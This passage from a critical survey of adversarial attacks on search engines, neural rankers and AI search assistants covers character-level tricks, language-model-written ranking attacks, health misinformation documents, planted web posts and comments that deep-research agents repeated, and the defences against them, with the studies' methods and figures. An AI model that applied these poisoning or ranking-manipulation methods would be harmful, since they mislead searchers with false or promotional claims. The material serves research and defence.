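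The control's surfacing score of 39% on Google looks oddly low, since a search for an ordinary title should return the page with that title. Boucher suspects that Google treated the control and the two joiner versions as duplicates and showed one of them at random. That would give each version a score of about 33%, close to the observed 39%, 45% and 34%.

Bing showed little sign of a defence. Ordinary queries found none of the indexed pages containing any of the three invisible characters, and altered queries found most of them. The summary table in *Boosting Big Brother* makes this hard to see because it subtracts the control's score. It lists lookalikes on Bing as −27% for surfacing, even though altered queries found 71% of the matching pages.

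Elasticsearch treated nearly every altered text as different from the original. The exception was the zero-width space, which hid pages from plain queries but did not let altered queries find them. The researchers concluded that Elasticsearch ignores this character in queries, but another of their tests makes that doubtful. When they put a random number of zero-width spaces in the titles alone, altered queries found 99% of the pages and plain queries found none. If Elasticsearch had ignored the spaces in queries, both kinds of query should have given the same results. It seems more likely that the engine treats a zero-width space as a break between words. A title with one between every pair of letters would then become a list of single letters, which match far too many articles.

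Randomly chosen lookalikes can look slightly wrong, so the Elasticsearch test also included a version with less noticeable ones chosen by hand. The two versions scored the same on both measures.

### Searches of the whole web and chat assistants

The researchers next searched the whole web with altered versions of 100 yes-or-no questions from a public dataset. They put one, three, five, seven or nine changes at random positions in each question and measured how much this disrupted the results. With three reordering changes, Google returned only about a tenth of its original results.

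They also tested two chat assistants that searched the web, Bing's (which ran on GPT-4) and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini). They entered each altered title from their Wikipedia copy in a new conversation and compared the web sources the assistants cited with those cited for the unaltered title. The table gives disruption as a percentage, after subtracting the score for unaltered text.

| Change | Google search, nine changes | Bing search, nine changes | Bing chat, altered title | Bard, altered title |
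|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 68 | 87 | 23 | 37 |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 21 | 61 | 18 | 28 |
| Zero-width joiner | 2 | 86 | 27 | 23 |
| Lookalikes | 77 | 88 | 93 | 100 |
| Reordering | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Backspace | not reported | not reported | 33 | 40 |
| Delete | 66 | 90 | 35 | 36 |

When the characters in a query were reordered, Bing often replaced the original results with documents whose own text was in fragments. One ResearchGate page, whose title was broken up letter by letter, came up for 79 different queries. Bing was apparently matching stray letters rather than the question.

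Invisible characters disrupted the assistants less than lookalikes or reordering did. Even these lower disruption scores may overstate the effect, because an assistant can cite different sources when asked the same question twice. The control's disruption score was about zero, so either the assistants cited identical sources every time or the researchers compared each unaltered answer with itself. In the second case, ordinary variation could account for part of the scores between 18% and 40%, but it could hardly explain scores of 93% or more.

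The test also covered only half of the fraudster's plan. It showed that altered questions changed which sources an assistant cited, but not that the fraudster's page would be cited.

### What outsiders can't control on a live index

Getting the pages indexed was a large part of the work. The researchers supplied site maps, submitted crawl requests and registered a friendlier domain name. After a year, Google had still not indexed some pages. Bing indexed fewer pages than Google, even after the researchers launched a second copy of the site and combined the results.

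The hiding scores cover only the pages that the search engines indexed. A real attacker would also have to get pages indexed, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that every planted page would work. Small samples also make the scores uncertain. If an engine had indexed 50 pages of one kind and all 50 stayed hidden, the true rate could still be as low as about 94%.

The researchers queried Google and Bing through APIs, which let them restrict a search to their own site. This restriction makes the hiding results more convincing, because the engine failed to find the right article by its ordinary title even when each search covered only pages with one kind of change. But it made surfacing easier, because the altered page competed for the top ten only with other pages on a site of about 800. The whole-web test removed the restriction but used no planted pages, so the researchers didn't test whether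 a planted page could reach the first page of an unrestricted search.

The test pages also had almost every letter altered, whereas the fraudster in the example would change only the drug's name. A page with one altered word might be easier to get indexed but would be harder to hide, because the engine could still find it through the rest of its text.

Finally, the attack depends on what the victim does. Anyone who retypes the drug's name removes the alteration, and some people go straight to a source they trust. Boucher and colleagues reply that the attacker needs only some readers to copy the name or click a link that runs the search for them. They didn't measure how many people would, so the experiments can't show how many the attack would mislead.

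### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence to implement is a warning. A search engine can use a short pattern-matching rule to check each query for invisible characters, direction controls, deletion characters and common lookalikes, and highlight any it finds so the user can retype the query. These warnings would be a nuisance, though, for people whose languages use these characters every day.

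A more thorough defence is for the engine to clean text before matching it, by removing invisible characters, carrying out the direction and deletion instructions, and replacing lookalikes with a standard letter. Unlike training filters to resist altered spelling, cleaning needs no new model. The engine has to clean both pages and queries, because cleaning only one creates new mismatches.

Removing invisible characters does little harm in English, but in other scripts they can affect how words look. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of similar attacks on models that read computer code, explains that the zero-width non-joiner keeps apart two characters that would otherwise join. Persian spelling uses it inside many everyday words. A search engine can reduce the damage by displaying the original text and using a copy without the invisible characters only for matching,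 but matching then ignores any distinction that the character marked.

Deleting direction controls could also scramble the display of Hebrew and Arabic, especially in text that contains English. Boucher recommends working out the order in which the text would appear on screen and storing the letters in that order. The engine then processes the letters in the order the reader sees them, and writers can keep using the controls.

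Lookalikes are the hardest to clean up. Replacing every Cyrillic letter with its Latin lookalike would corrupt Russian text, turning "сор", the Russian word for litter, into the English word "cop". People often mix languages in a sentence but rarely mix alphabets within a word, so Boucher proposes that the engine convert letters only in words that contain both Latin and Cyrillic, changing the minority to match the rest. This would catch the altered "paypal", but not an English word spelled entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes. It would also miss a capital "I" in place of a small "l", since both are Latin.

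*Bad Characters* tested a defence that avoids most of these rules. The researchers turned each text into an image, used optical character recognition to read it back, and gave the result to a translation model. On 500 altered sentences for each type of attack, the defence stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used lookalikes. However, it lowered the translation score on ordinary text by 6.2%, because the recognition software sometimes misread it. Applying the defence to every page in a web index would also take a lot of computing.

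Boucher and colleagues notified Google and Microsoft before publishing their results. The 2024 thesis describes the same experiments. How Google and Bing handle invisible characters in 2026 is unknown.

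## Attacks on neural ranking models

The fraudster in the previous section needed victims to search for a name with altered character codes. An attacker who wants a page to rank well for an ordinary query must instead compete with every other page on the subject, using words that readers can see. Such an attacker targets the neural ranking model, which is trained to score how relevant each document is to a query and orders the results by score.

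### How a ranker scores a document

Running a large model on millions of documents for every query would take too long, so most systems in these experiments work in two stages. A fast method, usually BM25, first picks 100 or 1,000 candidates, and the neural model then reranks them. BM25 scores each document by how often the query's words appear in it, giving rare words more weight.

A cross-encoder, a common type of reranker, joins the query and the document into a single text and outputs one number for the pair. A dense retriever instead turns the query and the document into separate lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores how closely the embeddings point in the same direction. The engine can compute the document embeddings in advance, so a dense retriever can search a whole collection without BM25.

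Only the order of the scores affects the results:

rank of a document = 1 + number of documents with a higher score

Ranking models are easier to attack than classifiers because an attacker can move a document up a place just by outscoring the next one, which may be only slightly ahead, whereas changing a classifier's label requires pushing the text across a fixed boundary.

Suppose seven pages compete for the query "remove wine stain", and page G, which sells a carpet cleaner, ranks last. The page's owner adds the word "stain" once, which raises its score from 0.690 to 0.735 (all scores are invented).

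| Page | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.910 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.740 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.730 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0.720 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0.710 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 0.700 | 6 | 7 |
| G | 0.690 → 0.735 | 7 | 3 |

A gain of 0.045 moves a page up four places here because the scores are close together. The same gain would not change the rank of page B, which scores 0.17 below page A.

The example also shows why validity is harder to judge for rankings than for classifiers. If the cleaner does remove wine stains, the extra word makes the page clearer and the higher rank may be correct. It is an error only if the page is no more useful to the searcher than before.

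### Word substitution and imitation

PRADA, an attack that later papers use as a benchmark, swaps important words for near-synonyms, much as TextFooler does with classifiers. The attacker finds these words using the gradients of a substitute model trained to approximate the target's rankings, so the attack doesn't need the target's scores.

*Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea of a substitute further. The attacker sends queries to the target, records the order of the results and trains a model to imitate it. Ordered lists give the attacker a lot of information, because ten results form 45 pairs, each showing which document the target ranked higher. The attacker then uses the imitation's gradients to find a trigger, a few added words that disturb the ranking, and tries it on the real target. The paper reports that this worked against several leading rankers.

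Both attacks did less well when *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) retested them on MiniLM, a small public cross-encoder, using documents that started between ranks 51 and 100. PRADA raised 59.8% of the documents but put only 1.2% in the top ten. The *Order-Disorder* attack raised 46.8% and put 1.4% in the top ten, but its documents fell 3.3 places on average. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the *Order-Disorder* attack is somewhat weaker because it keeps its triggers fluent and in context.

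PRADA did much better in *One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which gave it the target's own gradients. It raised the rank of 96.7% of documents with a BERT ranker and 69.8% with MonoT5, another public reranker. An attack that relies on a substitute model is limited by how well the substitute imitates the target, but the tests don't isolate this effect because they used different rankers and starting positions.

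### One added word

Karmakar and colleagues studied how little of a document an attacker needs to change to alter its ranking. Their attack averages the embeddings of the query's words and finds the vocabulary word closest to that average, which they call the query centre. It puts this word into the document in one of three ways. The first adds it at the start, and the second uses it to replace the most similar word in the document. Neither needs access to the ranker. The third is white-box and uses gradients to pick 20 promising positions, tries the word in each and keeps the best.

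The tests used MS MARCO, a public collection of 8.8 million short passages, with queries from the TREC Deep Learning tracks, which are public search evaluations. BM25 picked 100 candidates per query for the BERT ranker or MonoT5 to rerank. An attack counted as a success if the document rose at all. These are the results for the 43 queries from 2019:

| Attack | BERT: success | BERT: places gained | MonoT5: success | MonoT5: places gained |
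|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word at the start | 56.6% | 8.2 | 57.5% | 9.2 |
| One word replaced | 38.1% | 4.6 | 53.8% | 7.5 |
| One word, best position (white-box) | 91.0% | 13.0 | 65.2% | 11.8 |
| PRADA, many words (white-box) | 96.7% | 17.8 | 69.8% | 11.6 |

The paper's headline success rate of 91% is for the white-box attack on the weaker of the two rankers. An attacker without access to the model who simply put the word at the start of the document succeeded a little over half the time. Searchers may not see the document even when an attack succeeds, because one that climbs 13 places from rank 60 is still at rank 47. Karmakar and colleagues reply that such a rise can matter inside a search engine, where each stage passes only its best candidates to the next.

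Documents in the middle of the list, ranked roughly 40 to 80, were the most vulnerable. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that the top passages already score about as high as they can, while those at the bottom are too far off topic for one word to help. Closely spaced scores, as in the example above, could also contribute.

The only check on text quality was a separate model, which compared the original and altered passages and gave the one-word attacks similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.98 out of 1. These attacks change so little text that the score would probably stay high even if the change made the sentence nonsensical.

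### Sentences written by a language model

*Led to Mislead* describes CRAFT, an attack that adds a sentence to a document without changing the original text. The attacker sees only the order of the results. To train the attack, Bigdeli and colleagues had a language model write sentences that shared at least five key terms with the query and the top results but neither contained the query nor answered it. They inserted each sentence at several positions, reranked the document and had the model revise the sentences for up to five rounds. They then trained another language model on the sentences that had worked best, and trained it further to favour those that moved the document into the top ten.

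The researchers tested CRAFT on documents that MiniLM had ranked 51 to 100 or in the last five places among 1,000 candidates. They also gave the altered documents to four other public rankers. The table shows how many documents reached the top ten for queries from MS MARCO's development set.

| Ranker | Type | From ranks 51–100 | From the last five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (used in training) | Cross-encoder | 44.5% | 22.2% |
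| DistilRoBERTa | Cross-encoder | 43.1% | 23.5% |
| ELECTRA | Cross-encoder | 43.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | Embedding model | 27.6% | 4.6% |
| RankZephyr | Large language model | 19.0% | 5.6% |

The attack was almost as effective against the other two cross-encoders, perhaps because their developers had also trained them on MS MARCO. Its effectiveness fell more against rankers with other designs. The starting ranks come from MiniLM, so some documents began at different ranks under the other rankers.

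MiniLM was more vulnerable on the 2019 TREC queries than on the MS MARCO queries, with 79.5% of mid-ranked documents and 56.9% of bottom-ranked ones reaching the top ten. The choice of test queries may explain part of the difference. The researchers had failed to produce any strong example during training for 125 of the 200 MS MARCO test queries, although such queries made up only an eighth of the original sample. The MS MARCO figures may therefore be too low for a typical query.

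CRAFT promoted documents into the top ten more easily from ranks 51 to 100 than from the bottom of MiniLM's ranking, which is consistent with the finding that mid-ranked documents are the most exposed. It did raise every one of the bottom documents, but it adds about 20 tokens instead of one word, and a document at rank 1,000 can only move up.

Bigdeli and colleagues checked text quality with several automatic measures. The altered documents had about as many grammar errors as the originals. They were slightly more predictable to a language model, and another model scored their sentences as equally well formed. In a sample of 100, a spam detector based on word statistics flagged about as many altered documents as originals. In one example, altering a passage about tax forms for people employed by a congregation moved it from 72nd to 4th for a query about filling out an income tax return.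 The study used no human readers, who might have noticed that the passage still didn't explain how to fill one out.

*Led to Mislead* also states that the trained attack needs no further access to the ranker. However, its published procedure runs the ranker on every candidate sentence at every position and keeps the best combination. An attacker without access to the real target could use MiniLM for this step and rely on the attack transferring to the target.

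### Whole documents

An attacker can also publish a new document instead of altering an existing one. Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, tested this with health misinformation. They showed GPT-4o a few documents, usually about other questions, that human assessors had labelled harmful, and had it write a new one in the same manner.

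The questions came from two TREC collections, 22 on Covid-19 treatments and 27 on other medical claims. Each question had up to ten helpful and ten harmful documents written by people. The targets were MonoBERT, MonoT5 and two commercial embedding models from OpenAI. The researchers measured success by the help-defeat rate, which is the percentage of helpful documents that a false document outranks, averaged over all the generated documents.

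Documents based on examples from other questions had an average help-defeat rate of about 90%, and 97.2% for MonoT5 on the general medical questions. GPT-4o did about as well without these examples, when it received only the question and the false position to argue, with a rate as high as 99.2% for one ranker. Paraphrases of harmful documents written by people often had rates below 50%. A document written to address a question may have an advantage over an ordinary web page whether or not it is true. The experiments didn't include accurate documents written by the same model, so they don't show how much of the advantage came from the deception.

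The examples did make the documents harder to detect. On the Covid-19 questions, 82.9% of the documents based on examples passed a check for adversarial content, compared with fewer than half of those written without examples. However, GPT-4o both wrote the documents and performed the check.

Many of the high-ranking documents did not argue the false position. GPT-4o classified only 67.9% of the documents it had written from examples as taking that position on the Covid-19 questions. When a smaller DeepSeek model wrote the documents, they outranked about 95% or more of the helpful ones, but only 31.1% took the intended position. The success rate therefore overstates what the attacker achieved, as it does when word swaps ruin a review's meaning.

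### Adversarial training and its price

Developers can train a ranker on altered passages and penalise it whenever an alteration raises the score. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) applies this method to a dense retriever, a reranker and a reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training so that the chatbot learns to produce better ones. All three models score texts, so the researchers could use much the same attacks on each.

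The table shows results for the reranker. For typos and word swaps, the attacker could make up to 512 edits to an irrelevant passage and succeeded if the passage then ranked first. The average number of edits is in brackets, with each failure counted as 512. Inserting an unrelated sentence succeeded if it raised a relevant passage's score, and inserting a query succeeded if it made an irrelevant passage rank first. Ordinary quality is measured by NDCG@10, which is higher when the best documents are near the top of the first ten results.

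| Training | Typos | Word swaps (white-box) | Inserted sentence | Inserted query | Ordinary quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 21.1% | 3.08% | 61.5 |
| Against word swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 21.8% | 2.96% | 61.5 |
| Against inserted text | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 0.20% | 0.03% | 61.9 |
| Combined methods | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 0.32% | 0.03% | 62.4 |

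Training the reranker against word swaps did not protect it against inserted sentences, which matters because CRAFT inserts text. Training against inserted text made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to word swaps. Combining the methods gave the broadest protection and slightly improved ordinary ranking quality.

Typos and word swaps still had high success rates after combined training, but the training more than doubled the number of edits needed for typo attacks and white-box word swaps. The number of edits is more informative than the success rate because the test allowed 512 edits, enough to rewrite a short passage completely, and didn't require the result to make sense. Tamber and colleagues set the limit that high because smaller limits had made models look misleadingly robust.

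The other two models showed a similar pattern. With combined training, the success rate of inserted sentences fell from 31.2% to 10.4% for the retriever and from 2.33% to 0.03% for the reward model. Ordinary quality rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever, while the reward model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. This drop didn't seem to hurt chatbots trained with the more robust reward model, which won about 46% of comparisons judged by another language model, lost 40–43%, and tied the rest.

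Evidence is mixed on whether one of these methods, PGD, reduces ranking quality on ordinary data. PGD shifts the embeddings of the words slightly during training instead of changing the words. Tamber and colleagues found that it raised the reranker's quality on ordinary data from 61.5 to 62.2, while *RobustMask* reports that it lowered a BERT ranker's from 71.0 to 66.8 on the 2019 TREC queries. Tamber and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its effect on ordinary data, which probably limited any loss of quality.

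### What a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training offers no assurance against untried attacks. A certified defence is meant to provide that assurance through a mathematical proof. The certified defence in RobustMask hides a random share of a document's words, scores the rest, repeats this many times and averages the scores.

Suppose an attacker changes two words of a 58-word passage. If the defence hides 60% of the words, both changes are hidden in about 36% of the copies; if it hides 90%, both are hidden in roughly 80%. Those copies get the same score as before the attack, which limits how far the average score can rise. If the document in tenth place leads the one in eleventh by more than that limit, the defence can certify the top ten.

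A top-ten certificate guarantees, for one query and one list of candidates, that no document ranked below tenth can enter the top ten, even if an attacker replaces up to a stated number of its words with any others. CertDR, an earlier certified defence, assumed that the defender knew the attacker's list of synonyms.

The guarantee doesn't cover new documents, so it offers no protection against whole documents written by a language model. It also doesn't cover harmful documents that are already in the top ten, or attacks on the first stage that alter the list of candidates. It counts changes position by position, so inserting one word at the start shifts all the later words and can count as a change to nearly every one of them. The certificate is also subject to sampling error, because the defence estimates the averages from a sample of masked copies.

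*RobustMask* claims top-ten certificates for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. Elsewhere it claims to certify over 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of their content. These figures should be treated with caution because the formula printed in the paper makes the limit on an attack's effect too small. The formula multiplies the chance that at least one changed word remains visible by the probability of drawing one particular mask, although that chance already accounts for every mask.

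A two-word text shows the error. Suppose the defence hides one of the two words at random, and the ranker scores the text 1 if the attacker's word is visible and 0 if it isn't. Changing one word raises the average score from 0 to 0.5, but the formula allows a rise of at most 0.25. If the researchers' software used the printed formula, some of the certificates could be false.

The results against actual attacks don't depend on the formula. The attacks below changed at most 5% of a document, and an attack seems to count as successful if it moved a document from just outside the top ten into it. The figures are for a BERT ranker on the 2019 TREC queries.

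| Words hidden | Keyword stuffing | *Order-Disorder* attack | PRADA | Ordinary quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 29.3% | 78.6% | 71.0 |
| 30% | 64.3% | 12.2% | 38.1% | 71.7 |
| 60% | 33.3% | 14.6% | 33.3% | 71.5 |
| 90% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 23.8% | not tabulated |

Hiding 60% of the words blocked many attacks with almost no loss of ranking quality, whereas CertDR scored only 66.1 on the same queries. With BGE, a widely used embedding model, hiding 90% stopped every attack. That result is less impressive because the tables don't show how well BGE ranks ordinary queries with so many words hidden. The defence also takes more computing time. The researchers tested averages over 50 to 200 masked copies, so reranking 100 candidates would take at least 5,000 runs of the model instead of 100. The tests used general attacks, not adaptive ones designed to defeat masking.

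Keyword stuffing succeeded against the undefended ranker 92.9% of the time, while Tamber and colleagues found a 3.08% success rate for inserting the query. The two tests used different rankers and had different goals. Keyword stuffing needed to gain only about one place, whereas query insertion had to put an irrelevant passage first.

### From test collections to live search engines

These experiments used public collections, and none tested a live search engine. Google's ranking also depends on links between pages, site reputation and spam detection, none of which an extra sentence would improve. In every test except those on whole documents and the dense retriever, the target passage was already on the list of candidates, whereas a real page has to get onto that list first. The health test ranked each false document against at most ten helpful ones, far fewer than a page would compete with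 for a popular medical query.

The length of the attacked text also matters. MS MARCO passages average 58 words, so CRAFT's 20 or so tokens make up a large part of the altered text. In a 1,000-word article, the same sentence would be about 2% of the text and would probably have less effect, unless the search engine scores the article in short pieces.

Attackers would also find it hard to get feedback. CRAFT's training reranks a document after every trial sentence, which takes moments on a researcher's own computer. On Google, each trial would have to wait for a crawler to return, and some pages in Boucher and colleagues' experiment were still unindexed after a year. Imitating a live engine would also be hard, because its rankings reflect links and reputation as well as text, and a model trained only on the text would struggle to separate their effects.

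The results deserve to be taken seriously mainly because the attacks transfer between models. CRAFT's sentences worked on rankers that weren't used in its training, including a large language model, so an attacker can do the trial and error on their own models. BERT is one of Google's ranking systems, and a small difference in the text score could plausibly change the order of two pages with similar links and reputations. An attacker can also publish many pages and needs only a few to succeed.

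Adversarial text can therefore probably raise a page's relevance score on a live engine, but the laboratory success rates don't predict how often the page would reach the first page of results. They are a better guide for smaller search tools that rely on the text score alone. For instance, a company that lets customers search product reviews might rank them with BGE or one of OpenAI's embedding models, without any links or site reputations to factor in. Anyone who can post a review controls some of the text that the model ranks.

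## Planted web pages in AI search answers

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing a false article for his personal website. It ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat and put Germain first, crediting him with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Gemini copied the page almost word for word. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that only Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the false claims, though Gizmodo adds that Claude may simply have been slower to pick up the page.

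In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo later repeated the question, Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT made up a list of hypothetical champions and, when pressed, called Germain's title fake.

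By then, the systems could also retrieve news articles explaining the trick, so these better answers don't show that either company had fixed the underlying weakness. Germain had also published a page about hula-hooping champions in the traffic police. The host searched for them during the Scientific American interview, after the BBC story came out, and Google's AI Overview still described two of the invented officers as real.

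Germain had chosen an easy target because nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating journalists, whereas the attackers in the previous section had to outscore rival pages. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article claiming the title for herself, the chatbot she tested kept naming Germain. He thinks this was mainly because several other pages by then repeated his claim, including the BBC article that debunked it.

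He found the same weakness in answers that people might act on. A brand of cannabis gummies had got an AI system to describe its products as free from side effects, and answers recommending hair transplant clinics in Turkey came from press releases for those clinics.

### A false page read correctly

The tests in earlier sections checked whether a small change to a text altered the system's output when it shouldn't have. Germain instead wrote an article claiming that he was the champion, and the AI answers reported the claim accurately. Their error was treating one unsupported page as a reliable source, so a model unaffected by any synonym swap or invisible character would have given the same answer.

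It is not a fault for an AI search system to change its answers when someone publishes a new page, since it would otherwise be useless for news. A test has to compare the answers with and without the planted page, and record how much the attacker had to publish to change them. To check that the test is valid, the tester needs to know whether the planted claim is false, instead of whether an altered text kept its meaning, and the simplest way to be sure is to make up the subject of the claim.

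Generative engine optimization (GEO) is marketers' term for writing web content so that AI systems will retrieve, cite or recommend it. Much of this work is ordinary marketing, such as making a product page clearer. It becomes an attack when the publisher invents evidence or disguises an advertisement as independent advice. The planted text in this section makes claims but, unlike indirect prompt injection, contains no instructions to the model.

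### Comments on pages that agents keep finding

An attacker who doesn't own a well-placed website can post on someone else's. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies this approach against deep-research agents, which are AI systems that split a question into many web searches and write a long report with citations. An outsider can't predict the searches, but the Cornell Tech researchers found that differently worded questions on a subject often led to the same pages. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

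The public can add text to many of these recurring pages. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, and more than half of those came from Reddit.

To avoid putting false claims on the real web, Zhang and colleagues emulated the attack with software that intercepted each agent's Google search results. For each agent and topic, they targeted the public page that the agent had retrieved most often in earlier runs. When a search returned that page, the software added about 13 words to the short extract shown with the result. The added text recommended a product or business that didn't exist, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin. When the page didn't come up, the agent received the ordinary results.

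The researchers recorded whether the agent received the planted text (exposure), whether its report cited the altered page (citation), and whether the report named the invented business (mention). The attacker mainly wants a mention, and a citation doesn't guarantee one, because a report can cite a Reddit thread for other information without naming the invented restaurant.

The chance of a mention can be split into two parts:

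Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E]

Pr[E] is the share of runs with exposure, and Pr[M | E] is the share of those runs that led to a mention. The formula needs no term for mentions without exposure here because no agent named an invented business without receiving the planted text. For Co-STORM with one altered page, the calculation is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, so 30.7% of all reports named the business. The table gives the results for one and three altered pages.

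| Agent | Pages altered | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 66.1% | 40.9% | 61.9% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 64.6% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 52.5% | 32.8% | 41.7% |

The paper's abstract misdescribes the main result by stating that the agents cited the attacker's content in 38–51% of reports. The introduction gives that range as the rate of mentions among exposed runs, which the results support. With one altered page, the agents cited the page in 34–61% of all reports and named the invented business in 22–37%.

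Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the attacker's main obstacle is getting the planted text to the system. That is true of citations in Co-STORM, which cited the altered page every time it received it, but less true of mentions of the business. With one altered page, 24% of STORM's runs never received the planted text, and another 39% received it but didn't name the business.

### Longer pages and riskier subjects

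The agents normally received only a short extract from each Reddit page, because Reddit blocks simple downloads. In a second test, the researchers gave them full threads from an archive, with about 130 planted words at the end of three threads per topic. The planted words made up at most 4% of the retrieved text. The mention rate among exposed runs was 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink, roughly 9 to 12 percentage points lower than when the researchers altered three extracts. The abstract again presents these figures as citation rates, and attributes them to an attack on an entire Reddit community.

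Results also varied by subject. Once exposed, the agents named an invented roadside assistance company in 45–100% of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The researchers suspect the language model was less likely to treat an unknown currency as credible. The attack never reached agents researching weight-loss supplements, because their searches rarely returned the same public page twice.

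After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that they were already receiving this kind of planted text. The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such communities. It received the planted text in 99 runs and recommended a nonexistent compound in 46, or 10% of all runs. Among exposed runs, the rate was 46.5%, close to the 50.6% in the main test. The overall rate was therefore lower than in the main test mostly because fewer runs were exposed. Once exposed, Co-STORM was almost as likely to repeat planted medical advice as planted restaurant recommendations.

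The emulation probably overstates how often a real comment would reach an agent. It adds the planted words to every extract from the target page, whereas a real search engine shows about 25 words of its choosing, which might not include a new comment. The researchers also picked their targets from the agents' own search logs, which an outsider wouldn't have, and no moderator could delete the text. In the full-thread test, however, they put the planted text at the end, where an agent is most likely to cut it off. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the reports, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

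Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on commercial agents without changing the real web, but they counted how often those agents cited public sites. These sites accounted for 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748. OpenAI's agent may have read more of these pages than it cited, so the low count doesn't show that it was safe.

### Posts on the live web

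In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) published content about harmless subjects on the live web. They first asked each of ten AI search services 120 questions to find out which sites it cited. The services were ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, "Google AI" and six Chinese ones. Search Engine Journal points out that the paper doesn't specify which Google product the team tested.

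Each service drew heavily on a small number of sites. The top 20 accounted for anywhere from 20.5% of citations at DeepSeek to 70.8% at Wenxin, the assistant run by the Chinese search company Baidu. Between six and ten of each service's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. The researchers also tried opening accounts and posting on 22 publishing platforms, and rated 15 as having low or medium barriers to both.

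In April 2026, they published 27 articles on three subjects across nine platforms that the services often cited. The subjects were an invented concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an opinion on whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years, and an invented keyboard. The articles contained details, such as made-up names and numbers, that appeared nowhere else, so any that turned up in an answer had almost certainly come from the articles.

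The researchers then asked each service five questions on each subject every day for a week. The rates in the table include a service's answers only from the day it first cited the articles onward, so they exclude services that never cited them.

| Subject | Services that cited the articles | Answers with a citation | Answers with a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (63%) | 66 of 205 (32%) |
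| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (19%) | 3 of 85 (4%) |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |

Over the whole week, the services cited the articles in 176 of 1,004 answers, or 17.5%. The paper doesn't split the 1,004 answers by subject, but if each subject had a third of them, the citation rates would be about 39% for the concept, 5% for the opinion and 9% for the keyboard. Of the four English-language services, only Perplexity cited an opinion article, and none cited the keyboard articles.

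Competition from other pages is the obvious explanation, though Liu and colleagues warn that they can't isolate the cause, because the three subjects also differed in the kind of question asked. The Cactus Gravity Protocol was made up, so a search for it could find only the planted articles, while many other pages discuss programmers' jobs. The keyboard was also made up, but shopping questions about it could bring up pages on real keyboards.

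As in the Cornell Tech test, citation didn't guarantee that the attacker's claims reached the reader. After Perplexity first cited the articles on the invented concept, it cited them in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a planted detail. Grok cited them in 30 of 32 answers and repeated a planted detail in 17. Counting these details may understate the articles' influence, because an answer could explain the invented concept in general terms without repeating a planted detail.

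After testing the invented concept, the researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including foods, places and products, and published three posts on each. For nine of the ten topics, at least one answer cited a post or repeated a planted detail. The services cited the posts in 32.4% of 2,100 answers and repeated a planted detail in 28.8%.

### Where to publish, and how long it lasts

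Choosing the right site seemed to matter more than publishing many articles. For five little-known places, the researchers put one article on a site that the services often cited and a matching article on one they rarely or never cited. The services always picked up the article on the often-cited site first. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to get any response, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got none within a week.

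The WordPress result seems to contradict Germain's, since his personal website worked within a day. His was probably an established site belonging to a known journalist, while the Fudan site may have had no history or links, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

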